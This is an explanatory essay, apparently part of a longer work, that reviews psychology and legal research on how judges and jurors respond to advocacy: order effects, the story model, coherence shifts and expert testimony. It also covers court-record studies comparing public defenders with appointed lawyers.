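In a consultancy, the judge has to imagine the other side's case. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) tested whether people do this when it should be easy. In one of its six legal disputes, a shop manager had a union representative arrested for insisting on talking to employees on the shop floor. A neutral summary gave all the facts, including that the union contract let the shop restrict such conversations and that the shop had never done so before. The arguments for each side added no facts and drew fairly predictable conclusions.

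The 137 student participants read the summary alone, with one side's arguments, or with both sides' arguments. They then predicted how many of 20 people who had read both sides voted for the plaintiff. The average prediction was 12.3 votes among those who had read only the plaintiff's arguments, 9.5 among those who had read only the defendant's, and 11.3 among those who had read both. The instructions reminded them for every case that the voters had seen more than they had.

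Participants also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the right number. The average range was 10.4 votes wide after one side and 11.1 after both, so people who heard only one side were slightly more certain. Brenner and colleagues attribute this to the coherence of one-sided evidence, which forms a consistent story that evidence from the other side disrupts.

The evidence that one-sided readers were less accurate is weaker. Predictions were off by an average of 22 percentage points among people who read only the plaintiff's side, and by 18 points among those who read only the defendant's side or read both. In a later experiment, 203 students watched actors deliver closing speeches of nearly four minutes. The gap between the predictions of people who heard opposite sides grew to about five votes, and people who heard one side were again more certain. Their average error was 24 points,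 compared with 22 for people who heard both sides, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy here means predicting other people's votes, so the experiments don't show whether hearing both sides helps people reach the right verdict.

Across the six cases, one-sided arguments did the most harm when the two sides were about equally persuasive, and little harm when one side had an obvious advantage. Six cases is a small sample for this comparison, but the pattern makes sense because a judge who has heard only one side can more safely guess the outcome of a lopsided dispute.

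In their last experiment, Brenner and colleagues removed most of the bias with one question. They asked half of the 149 students whether they expected the missing side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between students who had read opposite sides was 2.7 votes among those who were asked, compared with 7.1 among those who were not. On average, the students who were asked expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker. This suggests that the others had failed to think about the missing side rather than dismissed it as weak.

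These students failed to allow for an advocate they never heard, while most of the judges in the stick game counted weak evidence against the advocate who showed it. Poor representation can therefore hurt a side in either way.

### The advantage of speaking last

An order effect is a change in the decision caused only by which side speaks first or last. The usual starting point for explaining it is the belief-adjustment model of Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in which people update their opinion after each item of evidence:

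C_new = C_old + w × (s − R)

C is the person's belief in a claim, from 0 to 1, and s is the strength of the new item, from −1 to 1. R is the reference point that s must exceed for the item to count in favour, and it is zero in the basic version for true-or-false questions. McKenzie and colleagues' demanding standard amounts to a higher R. The weight w is C_old when the item counts against the claim and 1 − C_old when it counts in favour. An opposing item therefore removes a fraction of the belief, and a supporting item closes a fraction of the gap between the belief and certainty. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast effect, in which the more strongly people believe something, the more an opposing item lowers their belief and the less a supporting item raises it.

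Suppose a juror starts out 50% sure of guilt and hears equally strong cases from the prosecution (0.6) and the defence (−0.6). If the prosecution goes first, the juror's belief in guilt rises to 80% and then falls to 32%. If the defence goes first, belief falls to 20% and then rises to 68%, so the side that speaks last wins in either order. If the defence's case is weaker, at −0.2, the juror ends at 64% when the prosecution goes first and 76% when the defence does, so the order matters less and the prosecution wins either way. The model predicts no order effect when both items support the same side.

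*A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) recounts an experiment in which 315 doctors estimated the chance that a patient had an infection. Their initial estimates averaged 67%. Among doctors who read her history and examination findings first, the average rose to 78%, then fell to 51% after they saw the laboratory results. Among those who saw the laboratory results first, it fell to 44%, then rose to 59% after they read the history and examination findings. Receiving the same information in a different order left the two groups 8 percentage points apart.

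Hogarth and Einhorn's rule fits these averages fairly well. The laboratory results reduced the doctors' belief by 35% of its previous level when they came last and by 34% when they came first. The history closed 33% of the gap between the doctors' belief and certainty when it came first but only 27% when it came last, and the simple rule can't explain that difference.

Other experiments have also found that later evidence carries more weight, an effect psychologists call recency. *Law and order effects* reports it in 407 law students' ratings of a murder suspect's guilt, although the researchers had expected early evidence to matter more. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), recency was larger when the conflicting items differed more in strength, as the model predicts, and it persisted after training. Experience doesn't reliably prevent order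 effects either. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found that experienced tax professionals were affected by the order of evidence but not by the client's preferred answer, while inexperienced ones were affected by the client's preference but not by order.

The way experimenters ask for judgments may create part of the effect. In Qiao and Lagnado's experiment, late evidence counted for more when people judged a legal case after each piece of evidence, but order made no detectable difference when people gave a single judgment at the end. With 159 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect. But the doctors also gave an estimate at every stage, as did the judges in the stick game, who gave too much weight to the second contestant's stick.

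One check that the theory of debate suggests is to record the judge's opinion after every turn, but doing so could itself make the last speaker more influential. A safer design would have some judges report their opinion throughout and others only at the end. Even asking for one final decision may not remove this recency effect from a long trial, since jurors may form provisional verdicts as they listen, perhaps by building a story out of the evidence.

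### Confidence and track records

A judge who can't check an argument may go by how sure the speaker sounds, and people generally find confident witnesses more credible. But in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found that an error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about the mistaken statement than if the witness had been unsure of it. The less confident witness could end up more credible.

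This is a reasonable way to treat confidence. A speaker who is sure only when right gives the judge useful information, and one confident mistake is a reason to doubt the speaker's other confident statements. But this doubt protects the judge only if someone exposes the mistake. A skilled opponent will look for one in cross-examination, but a weak opponent may leave it unexposed.

A lawyer can also make a friendly witness more confident, but no more accurate, by asking the easy questions first. The Psychonomic Society's *The dark side of easy questions* describes an experiment in which people answered the same questions in different orders. Those who began with the easy ones finished more confident than those who began with the hard ones, although both groups got about 20 right.

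Track records are a better guide where they exist. Suppose two advisers estimate the value of a house, and their independent errors are typically £10,000 and £20,000. Giving the estimates equal weight produces a typical error of about £11,200, which is worse than ignoring the less accurate adviser. The best weighting gives the more accurate adviser 80% and reduces the error to about £8,900. People need to know fairly well how accurate each adviser is to gain anything from the weaker one.

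Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. Advisers' reputations formed quickly and were easier to lose than to gain. Barnett and colleagues cite several studies in which even young children discounted information from people who lacked knowledge.

Advocates are harder to weigh than advisers. An adviser's record shows how often the adviser was right, but an advocate's wins depend on both skill and the merits of past cases, so they are weak evidence that the advocate's current side is right. A judge who trusts an advocate only for winning often will be easier to persuade but no more accurate. As in the ten-item dispute, it would help more to know how much of the available evidence the advocate usually finds.

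## Experiments with mock jurors and working judges

Trial jurors have a harder job than people who read a few paragraphs for each side. Witnesses testify days apart about parts of the same events, leave gaps and contradict one another. To study how people cope, researchers ask volunteers, called mock jurors, to decide simulated trials. As in the laboratory experiments, they change one thing at a time, such as the order of the evidence or the quality of an expert's research. Researchers have also put similar questions to court judges, but in fewer experiments.

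### How jurors build a story

In the 1980s the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors turn the evidence into a story about what happened and then judge the story, rather than weighing the evidence item by item. Their paper *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* divides this process into three stages.

While listening, jurors put events in order and connect them through causes and motives, filling the gaps with guesses from their own experience. The judge then tells them what each possible verdict requires, and they look for the verdict that best fits their story. For example, a juror who believes that the defendant was pinned against a wall must decide whether this counts as being unable to escape, which the law may require for self-defence. If the story doesn't clearly meet every requirement for guilt, the juror will probably acquit.

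A juror may build several stories from the same evidence. According to *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (Hastie and Pennington, 1996), jurors accept a story if it explains most of the evidence and is coherent, meaning that it is consistent, plausible and complete. They are more confident in a story if it is the only coherent one they can find.

These tests are mostly reasonable, but completeness can mislead. A motive makes a story more convincing, but each guess added to the story could be false. If a story depends on five independent guesses, each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is about 33%. Hastie and Pennington warn that jurors give too little weight to the credibility of sources and the strength of each inference.

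The two sides in a criminal trial can use stories differently. At the 1995 trial of the former football player O.J. Simpson for two murders, the prosecutors told a single story with a detailed timeline, running from a violent marriage to the killings. The defence offered several, including that professional killers had committed the murders, that the police had framed Simpson, and that careless technicians had contaminated the blood samples. Jurors didn't need to be sure of any of these to doubt the prosecution's story. The prosecutors also committed early to a detailed account of the investigation, and the defence found many small inconsistencies in it. Hastie and Pennington wrote after the acquittal and call their analysis speculative, so the case illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

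Jurors also use stories to interpret the law, sometimes wrongly. In one of Pennington and Hastie's mock trials, the instructions on self-defence required the defendant to have tried every means of avoiding a fight. Many jurors imagined what he should have done, concluded that he should never have gone where the fight happened, and decided he had lost his right to self-defence.

### The same evidence in a better order

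If jurors judge stories, an advocate who makes a story easy to build should win more often with the same evidence. Pennington and Hastie tested this with a real case in which Johnson killed Caldwell after an encounter outside a bar. The prosecution called it murder, and the defence called it self-defence. According to OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011), they reduced the trial to 119 short statements and presented each side's statements either in the order of its story or grouped by witness, much as in the original trial.

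The share of guilty verdicts was 78% when only the prosecution's evidence came in story order and 31% when only the defence's did. Pennington and Hastie's paper, *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1988), also gives the results when both sides used the same order.

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosecution in story order** | 59% guilty | 78% guilty |
| **Prosecution in witness order** | 31% guilty | 63% guilty |

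Pennington and Hastie found that organising the testimony made little difference to the verdicts when it was done for both sides or for neither. When only one side's testimony was organised, that side won 78% of the time as the prosecution and 69% as the defence. This corresponds to a persuadability score of about 0.24, nearly three times the effect of the rhetorical devices that Liu and colleagues added to debates over detective stories. The merits were identical throughout, so the difference came from presentation. However, lawyers can't usually rearrange testimony as freely as Pennington and Hastie did with written statements.

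In a companion experiment, people took a surprise memory test after giving their verdicts. They remembered more statements from whichever side's story matched their verdict. They also "remembered" statements they had never been shown but which followed from that story. A juror who later tries to check a verdict against the evidence may therefore be checking it partly against the story they had accepted.

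More recent work suggests that people who wait to judge a case as a whole don't simply combine their opinions of its parts. Qiao and Lagnado asked mock jurors how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent, then used these ratings to calculate what each juror should conclude. Jurors who gave an opinion after every piece came close to the calculated answer. Among those who heard the whole prosecution case and then the whole defence case, the average estimate of guilt was 50%, although their ratings implied 63%. This gap did not appear when the defence went first, and the story model doesn't obviously explain why.

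### How a leaning spreads

A juror who has begun to favour one story may start to see the evidence differently. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, studied this with an invented libel case. An investor, Smith, posted a warning about a software company, Quest, on an internet message board. Quest's share price collapsed, and the company went bankrupt and sued him.

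The two sides disagreed about whether the warning was well founded, whether it caused the collapse, why Smith posted it, whether he broke a company rule, whether the law should regulate speech on the internet, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. The last point mattered because libel law covered newspapers but not telephone companies.

Before reading the case, students separately rated claims similar to those in it on a scale from −5 to 5, and their ratings on different points were mostly unrelated. After giving a verdict, students who favoured Quest on one point tended to favour it on the others too. Average support for Quest's arguments rose from 0.37 to 1.42 among students who decided for Quest, and fell from −0.20 to −1.56 among those who decided for Smith. The 48 students in the main analysis split 26 to 22 on the verdict, yet three quarters chose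 one of the two highest confidence levels on a five-point scale.

Holyoak and Simon call this movement a coherence shift. It can produce unjustified confidence from balanced evidence. Suppose three arguments each double the odds on A and three each halve them, so the judge should end at even odds. A judge who leans slightly towards A might instead treat each argument for A as tripling the odds, and each argument for B as dividing them by only 1.5. None of these ratings is absurd on its own, but together they bring the odds to 3³/1.5³, or 8 to 1, which is an 89% chance that A is right.

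The students might have been defending verdicts they had already given. To test this, Holyoak and Simon told some of them to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding, and asked them for ratings in the meantime. The ratings had already shifted by about as much as they ever would. But these students had just stated which way they were leaning, so the result doesn't show whether the shift began before they had any preference.

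In a further experiment, Holyoak and Simon tilted the students towards one side themselves. They told 32 students that Smith had a history of honest criticism of companies, and another 32 that he had a history of harming and libelling them. In the first group, 28% decided for Quest, compared with 78% in the second. The second group also favoured Quest more on points other than Smith's motive.

Some of this shift may be reasonable. A man with a history of libel is more likely to have posted an unfounded warning, and perhaps to have broken a company rule. His character has no bearing on whether the internet resembles a newspaper or whether the law should regulate online speech, and on both points the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. The first experiment gives better evidence of an unreasonable shift. Students rated the two comparisons about equally before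 the case, then strongly preferred whichever one suited their verdict.

The effect carried over to a second case, a dispute about staff bonuses at a different company. Students who had read about the dishonest Smith became more favourable to whichever party compared the internet to a newspaper, including on the unrelated question of who deserved credit for the company's profits. However, their verdicts in the second case didn't differ reliably from the other group's.

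In *It Must Have Been Him*, Carbone (2015) gave 306 mock jurors a criminal case, randomising the order of the evidence and which way each item pointed, and again found coherence shifts. The jurors were unaware that their opinions of the evidence had changed. Neither asking them to justify their decisions nor asking them to play devil's advocate as they considered each item reduced the shifts.

A coherence shift gives an advocate's early success or failure too much weight. If an advocate handles one point badly and the judge starts to lean the other way, their sound arguments on other points will look weaker too. Carbone observes that appeal courts often assume the opposite. Under the doctrine of harmless error, they may let a verdict stand despite a mistake about one piece of evidence, on the grounds that it probably didn't affect the rest of the case.

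*How Well Do Jurors Reason* distinguishes between people who select evidence to build a single story, ignoring whatever doesn't fit, and people who build several stories and test them against the evidence. Those who built a single story chose more extreme verdicts and were very certain of them, so a judge's confidence is a poor sign that the judge has considered the other side.

### When an expert's research is flawed

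Many mock trials have no correct verdict, but researchers can still test whether jurors notice flaws in expert testimony. They can describe a study with a known flaw to some jurors and a sound version to others, then compare how the two groups rate it.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made judges responsible for keeping unreliable expert evidence out of federal trials. It also relied on opposing evidence and cross-examination to expose weak evidence that is admitted. Levett and Kovera's *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors* tested whether an opposing expert exposes such evidence. Mock jurors read a trial transcript with a defence expert whose research was either sound or flawed. The transcript included either no opposing expert, a prosecution expert who gave standard testimony, or a prosecution expert who addressed the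 defence expert's methods.

Mock jurors who heard from an opposing expert convicted more often, whether or not the defence expert's research was sound and whether or not the opposing expert had discussed it. The disagreement made jurors more sceptical of experts in general without helping them recognise flawed research.

Some extra doubt is reasonable when two experts disagree, but doubting both equally doesn't improve accuracy. In the invented figures below, half of all experts are sound, and a juror is correct when they believe a sound expert or disbelieve a flawed one.

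| Jurors' response | Believe a sound expert | Believe a flawed expert | Right about the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Opposing expert makes them doubt everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Opposing expert helps them see the flaw | 70% | 40% | 65% |

Advocates can also exploit general doubt, as in the middle row. A side facing a sound expert can hire someone to disagree and gain about as much as it would against a flawed expert.

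### What cross-examination can expose

Cross-examination might do better because the expert has to admit the flaw, but the results depend heavily on the flaw. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* describes an experiment in which Kovera and Jacqueline Austin Chorn tested a subtle one in 2019. A psychologist testified about a child's intelligence test, and 192 mock jurors decided the case. In one version, she had tested only children whom school officials thought might need remedial classes, so her expectations could have affected the results. In another, the test was less reliable.

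In Chorn and Kovera's experiment, a psychologist under cross-examination explicitly admitted that her expectations might have made her test invalid, or told the mock jurors how reliable the test was. This testimony didn't help the jurors judge the quality of the evidence. Chorn and Kovera doubted that a lawyer could fit much more explanation into a cross-examination.

Two earlier studies, including one by Austin (later Chorn) and Kovera in 2015, had found that cross-examination did help jurors notice a missing control group, meaning a comparison group that didn't receive the treatment. Most people can see why a study of sick rats needs some rats that weren't exposed to the chemical. It is less obvious why an expert shouldn't know what result to expect, and a juror who doesn't understand this gains little from hearing the expert admit to knowing.

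Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, gave 192 students a case in which one side's expert had stronger evidence than the other's. A worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused his cancer, and each side's expert described a study on rats. The strong study had a control group and a realistic way of giving the rats the chemical, and other scientists had reviewed it before publication. The weak study lacked all three. Half of the students heard the strong study from the worker's expert and half from the company's, so a general preference for one side couldn't explain the results.

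Every student heard lawyers question both experts' qualifications, pay and history of testifying. Half also heard the lawyers expose the flaws in the weak study. Before discussing the case, this half averaged 16.3 on a 22-point scale of confidence in the verdict that matched the stronger science, compared with 15.3 for the others. Salerno and colleagues report a clear benefit in their statistical model, but the difference between these averages is small, about 0.15 standard deviations.

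Students who heard only the personal attacks rated the weak expert slightly more credible than the strong one, at 4.88 against 4.64 on a six-point scale. Questions about the flaws lowered the weak expert's rating to 4.45 and the strong expert's only to 4.52. The questions therefore reduced the weak expert's credibility more, unlike the opposing testimony in Levett and Kovera's experiment. *Mock jurors' judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment with 55 students, in which cross-examination affected judgments by lowering opinions of the poor expert but not the good one.

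In each of these experiments, the researchers wrote the questions and knew where the flaw was, but a real lawyer has to find it. A lawyer who can't will probably criticize the expert's fees and qualifications instead, and those criticisms apply equally well to an expert who is right.

### Credentials and jargon

When jurors can't follow an expert's testimony, they may judge it by the expert's credentials. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 adults an hour-long video of an earlier version of the PCB case. The worker's expert spoke either in technical language or in plain English, and had either degrees from famous universities and a long list of publications or more modest qualifications. The company's expert was always highly qualified and hard to follow.

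The plain version said that PCBs caused "liver disease" in animals, while the technical one used terms such as "hepatomegalocytosis". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions contained equivalent information. The table shows jurors' average estimate of the probability that PCBs caused the worker's cancer, and the share of jurors who decided in his favor.

| Worker's expert | Probability that PCBs caused the cancer | Decided for the worker |
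|---|---|---|
| Technical language, impressive credentials | 96% | 91% |
| Technical language, modest credentials | 49% | 64% |
| Plain language, impressive credentials | 53% | 64% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 70% | 83% |

Better credentials made the expert much more convincing when the testimony used technical language, but not when it used plain language. In plain language, the expert with modest credentials did slightly better, though that difference could be due to chance. The probability estimates are stronger evidence than the verdicts. Cooper and colleagues report the verdict gap of 91% against 64% as highly significant, but with only 12 and 16 people in the two technical-language groups, a gap that large would occur by chance nearly one time in five.

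Relying on credentials can be reasonable if better-qualified experts are more often right. But the highly qualified expert was also more convincing when he was harder to understand, so a side with a distinguished expert and a weak study might do better to leave the jargon in.

### Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure in the laboratory

In all of these experiments, the researchers fix what the jurors hear. Other experiments vary who finds and presents it, as the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker did in the 1970s to compare adversarial and inquisitorial procedure.

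In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972), Thibaut, Walker and Lind led some participants to expect a particular verdict before they heard a case. This expectation had less influence when two opposing advocates presented the evidence than when one neutral person presented it. An advocate may therefore help a side the judge is prejudiced against, even without finding new facts.

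In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), the same three researchers studied how advocates search for evidence by having law students buy facts about a case. When most of the facts were against their client, partisan investigators searched harder than neutral ones. Dewatripont and Tirole's theory of advocates predicts this extra effort, but it came mainly from the side with the worse case, so the two sides looked more evenly matched to the person deciding than they were.

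The economist Michael Block and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, studied cases in which one side privately knew a fact that hurt it. Inquisitorial questioning uncovered more when the opponent had no hint of the fact, but adversarial questioning did better when the opponent had some clue. Even a motivated opponent needs to know roughly what to ask. When one side holds nearly all the information, a judge who asks questions may be a better safeguard than a poorly informed advocate.

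### Court judges

Court judges have training and experience that jurors lack, and they are supposed to be the first safeguard against weak expert evidence. Chorn and Kovera gave 111 court judges and 95 lawyers a summary of the intelligence-test case. Neither the reliability of the test nor the tester's expectations affected whether the court judges would admit the evidence or how they rated its quality. The lawyers rated an unreliable test lower, but were no more likely to ask the court to exclude it.

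In an earlier experiment, Florida court judges were about as likely to admit a study with serious flaws, such as a missing control group, as a sound one. In a survey that helps explain this result, 91% of state court judges thought they should screen expert evidence, but only 52% felt their education had prepared them to do it, and very few understood ideas such as error rates.

Lawyers' objections don't make up for this. When asked about an expert hired by the other side, 95% of lawyers said they would try to have the testimony excluded, whatever its quality, so a court judge can learn little from their objections. According to Palo Alto University, jurors are less critical of research presented at trial than of research they read elsewhere, perhaps because they assume the court has checked it. A court judge may therefore admit a flawed study in the hope that the trial will expose its flaws,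 and the jurors may trust the study because it was admitted.

The best-known experiments on court judges come from Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), they tested 167 US federal magistrate judges. One group read about a serious injury and decided how much to award. Another group read the same case, but first had to rule on a meritless request by the defence to dismiss it because the claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The first group awarded an average of $1,249,000 and the second $882,000, so the low figure in that request reduced the average award by 29%.

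Another problem tested how the magistrate judges combined evidence. In it, a barrel falls from a warehouse and injures someone. Workers secure barrels carelessly once in 1,000 times. A carelessly secured barrel has a 90% chance of falling, and a properly secured one has a 1% chance. Out of 100,000 barrels, workers would secure 100 carelessly, and 90 of those would fall. Of the 99,900 they secured properly, 999 would fall. Only 90 of the 1,089 falls, or about 8%, would be due to carelessness.

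About 40% of the magistrate judges correctly chose 0% to 25%, the lowest of four ranges. Another 40% chose the highest, 76% to 100%. An advocate for the injured person could win over many of the judges who chose the highest range just by stressing the 90% figure and leaving the opponent to explain the rest.

Even so, Guthrie and colleagues concluded that the magistrate judges handled this kind of problem somewhat better than lay people. The judges were also somewhat less affected by whether an offer was described as a gain or a loss. They weren't clearly better at resisting irrelevant numbers, or at ignoring a known outcome when judging what had been predictable.

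Professional experience seems to help most with familiar legal tasks. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), the same researchers found that court judges often failed to disregard facts they were legally required to ignore, such as a privileged conversation between a lawyer and a client. But learning that a search had found evidence didn't noticeably sway their decisions about whether the police had good enough grounds for it. Judges have detailed rules for that question and decide it regularly.

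Hastie and Pennington saw a similar difference when four trial judges worked through two of their mock cases. The judges built stories too, but they knew from the start which facts each verdict would require and looked for them. They spent more time than jurors on whether witnesses were credible and how strongly the evidence supported each conclusion. At the end, they often matched the story to a case they had decided. Four people are too few to show how common this is. A remembered case can also mislead if it resembles the new one only in superficial ways.

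Lawyers may resist coherence shifts better than jurors do. Carbone found no such shifts among public defenders, but they were considering plea bargains rather than verdicts, so the difference may come from the task as much as from their experience.

### Short trials without consequences

Critics object that mock jurors spend only an hour or two on a case and that nobody goes to prison if they are wrong. Real jurors have more reason to concentrate, but effort wouldn't solve every problem in these experiments. Someone who doesn't know what "hepatomegalocytosis" means can't work it out by concentrating harder. The court judges who missed the flaws in expert evidence were doing a simplified version of their normal work.

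Real trials can last much longer than a one-hour video, and this could change the results in either direction. Simpson's jurors heard evidence for months. Jurors who hear weeks of evidence have more to forget and probably rely more on a story to organise it. But they also hear more witnesses, so a single expert or a badly ordered piece of testimony may matter less, and a lawyer who starts poorly has time to recover.

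The format of a simulated trial can reverse the effect of the order of evidence. Thibaut and Walker had claimed that later evidence generally carries more weight in criminal trials. In *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, Pennington (1982; not Nancy Pennington) argued that earlier experiments hadn't reproduced the structure of a trial. When he reproduced it, mock jurors convicted most often if the prosecution's strongest witnesses came first.

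Researchers also choose evenly balanced cases, because almost everyone would reach the same verdict in a one-sided case whatever the lawyers did. Presentation is most likely to matter when the evidence is balanced, so the 47-point swing in the Johnson trial should be close to the largest effect that changing the order of evidence can have, rather than a typical one. In most real disputes, the evidence may favour one side too strongly for better organisation to change the result.

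## What court records show about better and worse lawyers

Researchers who use court records can study decisions that could send someone to prison, so they don't have to ask whether real stakes would change the result. But clients and lawyers choose each other. A defendant with money may hire a well-known lawyer, and a well-known lawyer may turn down a hopeless case. If that lawyer wins often, the records don't show whether the reason is the lawyer's skill or the strength of the cases.

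Some American courts unintentionally make it possible to separate a lawyer's effect from the strength of the case. About 80% of criminal defendants in the United States rely on lawyers provided by the state, and a few courts assign those lawyers in rotation. Over many cases, chance gives each lawyer a similar mix of guilty and innocent clients, and of strong and weak evidence, so a large and lasting difference in results must come from the lawyers.

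### Murder cases in Philadelphia

Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, studied a rotation of this kind. From April 1993, a court clerk in Philadelphia logged murder defendants who couldn't afford a lawyer and sent every fifth defendant to the Defender Association, a non-profit with salaried public defenders. Judges appointed private lawyers for the other four. Anderson and Heaton followed 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. The two groups differed in age, neighbourhood and criminal record no more than chance would produce.

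The rotation decided only who first represented each defendant. Some defendants later found the money to hire a lawyer. The Defender Association also had to give up cases in which it had a conflict of interest, such as having once represented a witness, and took others in their place. By the formal arraignment, an early court hearing, only 59% of the defendants assigned to the Defender Association had a public defender, as did 16% of the other defendants.

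Anderson and Heaton compared defendants by the lawyer they were first assigned, even if they later switched, because those who switched may have had unusual cases that would bias a comparison by final lawyer. Of those assigned to the Defender Association, 19.5% received life sentences, compared with 26.2% of the others, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. But the assignment changed the type of lawyer for only about 44% of defendants. If the difference in lawyers caused the whole gap, it must have lowered those defendants' chance of a life sentence by about 15 percentage points (6.7/0.44).

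Statisticians call this method instrumental variables. It assumes that the clerk's log affected the sentence only by changing the lawyer. It measures the effect only for defendants whose lawyer depended on their place in the log, not for those who would have hired their own lawyer anyway. The last column of the table shows the estimates after further adjustment for small differences between the groups.

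| Outcome | Assigned an appointed lawyer | Assigned a public defender | Estimated effect of a public defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% | 4 points lower, could be chance |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% | 11 points lower |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% | 16 points lower |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 9.8 years | 2.6 years shorter |
| Pleaded guilty to at least one charge | 28.1% | 38.4% | 21 points higher |

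In relative terms, public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19%, life sentences by 62% and expected time in prison by 24%. The evidence for the effect on murder convictions is much weaker than for the other two. Without the adjustment, the estimated effect is only 5 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. With it, the effect is barely statistically significant by the usual test, and is no longer significant once Anderson and Heaton allow for the number of outcomes they examined. The effects on life sentences and time in prison remain significant even then.

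Most of this effect would not have shown up with older methods. When Anderson and Heaton compared defendants by the lawyer each ended up with and adjusted for differences visible in the records, public defenders seemed to reduce the chance of a life sentence by only 5 percentage points and had no apparent effect on murder convictions.

The records show that at least one type of lawyer often got the wrong result. If the type of lawyer changes the rate of life sentences by 16 points, then at least 16 in every 100 of these defendants would get a life sentence with one type and avoid it with the other, and the two sentences can't both be right for the same crime. The records don't establish who was guilty, so they can't show which type got more accurate results.

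### How the public defenders differed

Anderson and Heaton interviewed three judges, four current or recent public defenders and 13 lawyers who had taken appointments. Most of the differences they heard about between public defenders and appointed lawyers were in how they prepared cases. The Defender Association put two lawyers on every murder case, along with investigators and specialists who looked into the defendant's life for reasons to reduce the sentence. It had its own money for expert witnesses. Most appointed lawyers worked alone and had to ask a judge to pay for an expert.

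The fees also discouraged preparation. An appointed lawyer received a flat $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court. Lawyers earned nothing more for extra weeks of investigation, but could earn as much from five full days of trial as from all their preparation. One appointed lawyer thought time with the client was "highly overrated". Another had complained in 2001 that courts would often approve $500 for an expert when a good medical expert cost at least $2,500 a day. Hinton's lawyer in Alabama had struggled to find a firearms expert under what he mistakenly thought was a similar limit.

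Some interviewees believed the appointed lawyers were as good as the public defenders in the courtroom, or better. This is compatible with the results, because a lawyer who speaks well but hasn't looked for a second expert still gives the jury a weak case.

The interviews are weaker evidence than the rotation. Anderson and Heaton found interviewees by asking each one to suggest others, and Anderson had worked for the Defender Association, in a unit handling death-penalty appeals, until 2004. But in 40 Philadelphia death-penalty cases in which courts had found an appointed lawyer's work constitutionally inadequate, they again found failures to prepare, including a lawyer who had never met his client before the trial.

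### Results settled before trial

About 80% of the Philadelphia defendants were convicted of something, whichever kind of lawyer they had. The public defenders' clients were much more likely to plead guilty to a lesser charge, which spared them a murder conviction and the risk of a life sentence. Appointed lawyers took more cases to trial but won few extra acquittals. Much of the difference in outcomes therefore arose in negotiations with prosecutors, before any judge or jury had weighed the two sides' arguments.

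The public defenders also lost a smaller share of the cases they contested. Of every 100 defendants with appointed lawyers, 28 pleaded guilty and 52 of the other 72 were convicted, a rate of 72%. Of every 100 defendants with public defenders, about 49 pleaded guilty. If the overall conviction rate was still 80%, 31 of the other 51 were convicted, a rate of 61%.

Better selection of cases could produce this pattern even if the public defenders were no more persuasive at trial. Suppose two lawyers are equally good in court, and each has 100 clients. Sixty clients face strong evidence and have a 90% chance of conviction at trial, and 40 face weaker evidence and have a 50% chance. The first lawyer accepts whatever the clients want, and 30 of them plead guilty more or less at random. This lawyer loses 74% of the 70 trials that remain. The second lawyer persuades 50 of the 60 clients facing strong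 evidence to plead guilty, and loses 58% of the 50 trials that remain.

Anderson and Heaton accept that their data can't separate these explanations. One appointed lawyer described a "defense lawyer syndrome", in which a lawyer working alone comes to think the case is stronger than it is. Such a lawyer may go to trial when the client should have taken the prosecutor's offer. Colleagues who question the case before trial can prevent this mistake, even if they add nothing to the closing argument.

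Plea bargaining still depends partly on persuasion, because prosecutors make offers with a possible trial in mind. If a conviction would bring 20 years, a prosecutor who expects to win 80% of the time can expect an average of 16 years from a trial. Against a better-prepared lawyer, the prosecutor might expect to win only 60% of the time, which lowers the average to 12 years and makes a shorter offer attractive. So if juries are easy to sway, good lawyers will get better deals for their clients even in cases that never reach a jury.

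Bargaining matters even more in the federal courts, where nearly everyone is convicted. Iyengar (2007), in *An Analysis of the Performance of Federal Indigent Defense Counsel*, compared salaried public defenders with private lawyers whom the courts paid by the hour. About 97% of defendants were found guilty, and the private lawyers' clients were only 0.3 percentage points more likely to be among them. To measure the difference in punishment, Iyengar calculated each group's expected sentence:

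expected sentence = P × S_plea + (1 − P) × S_trial

Counting acquittals and dismissals as zero, the expected sentence was nearly eight months longer with a private lawyer. Iyengar attributed a little more than half of the difference to how well lawyers negotiated pleas and sentences, and most of the rest to their choice of which cases should end in a plea. The private lawyers were over 8 percentage points less likely to get a plea to a lesser charge. They took about 20 days longer to finish a case, and until shortly before the study they had earned more per hour in court than outside it.

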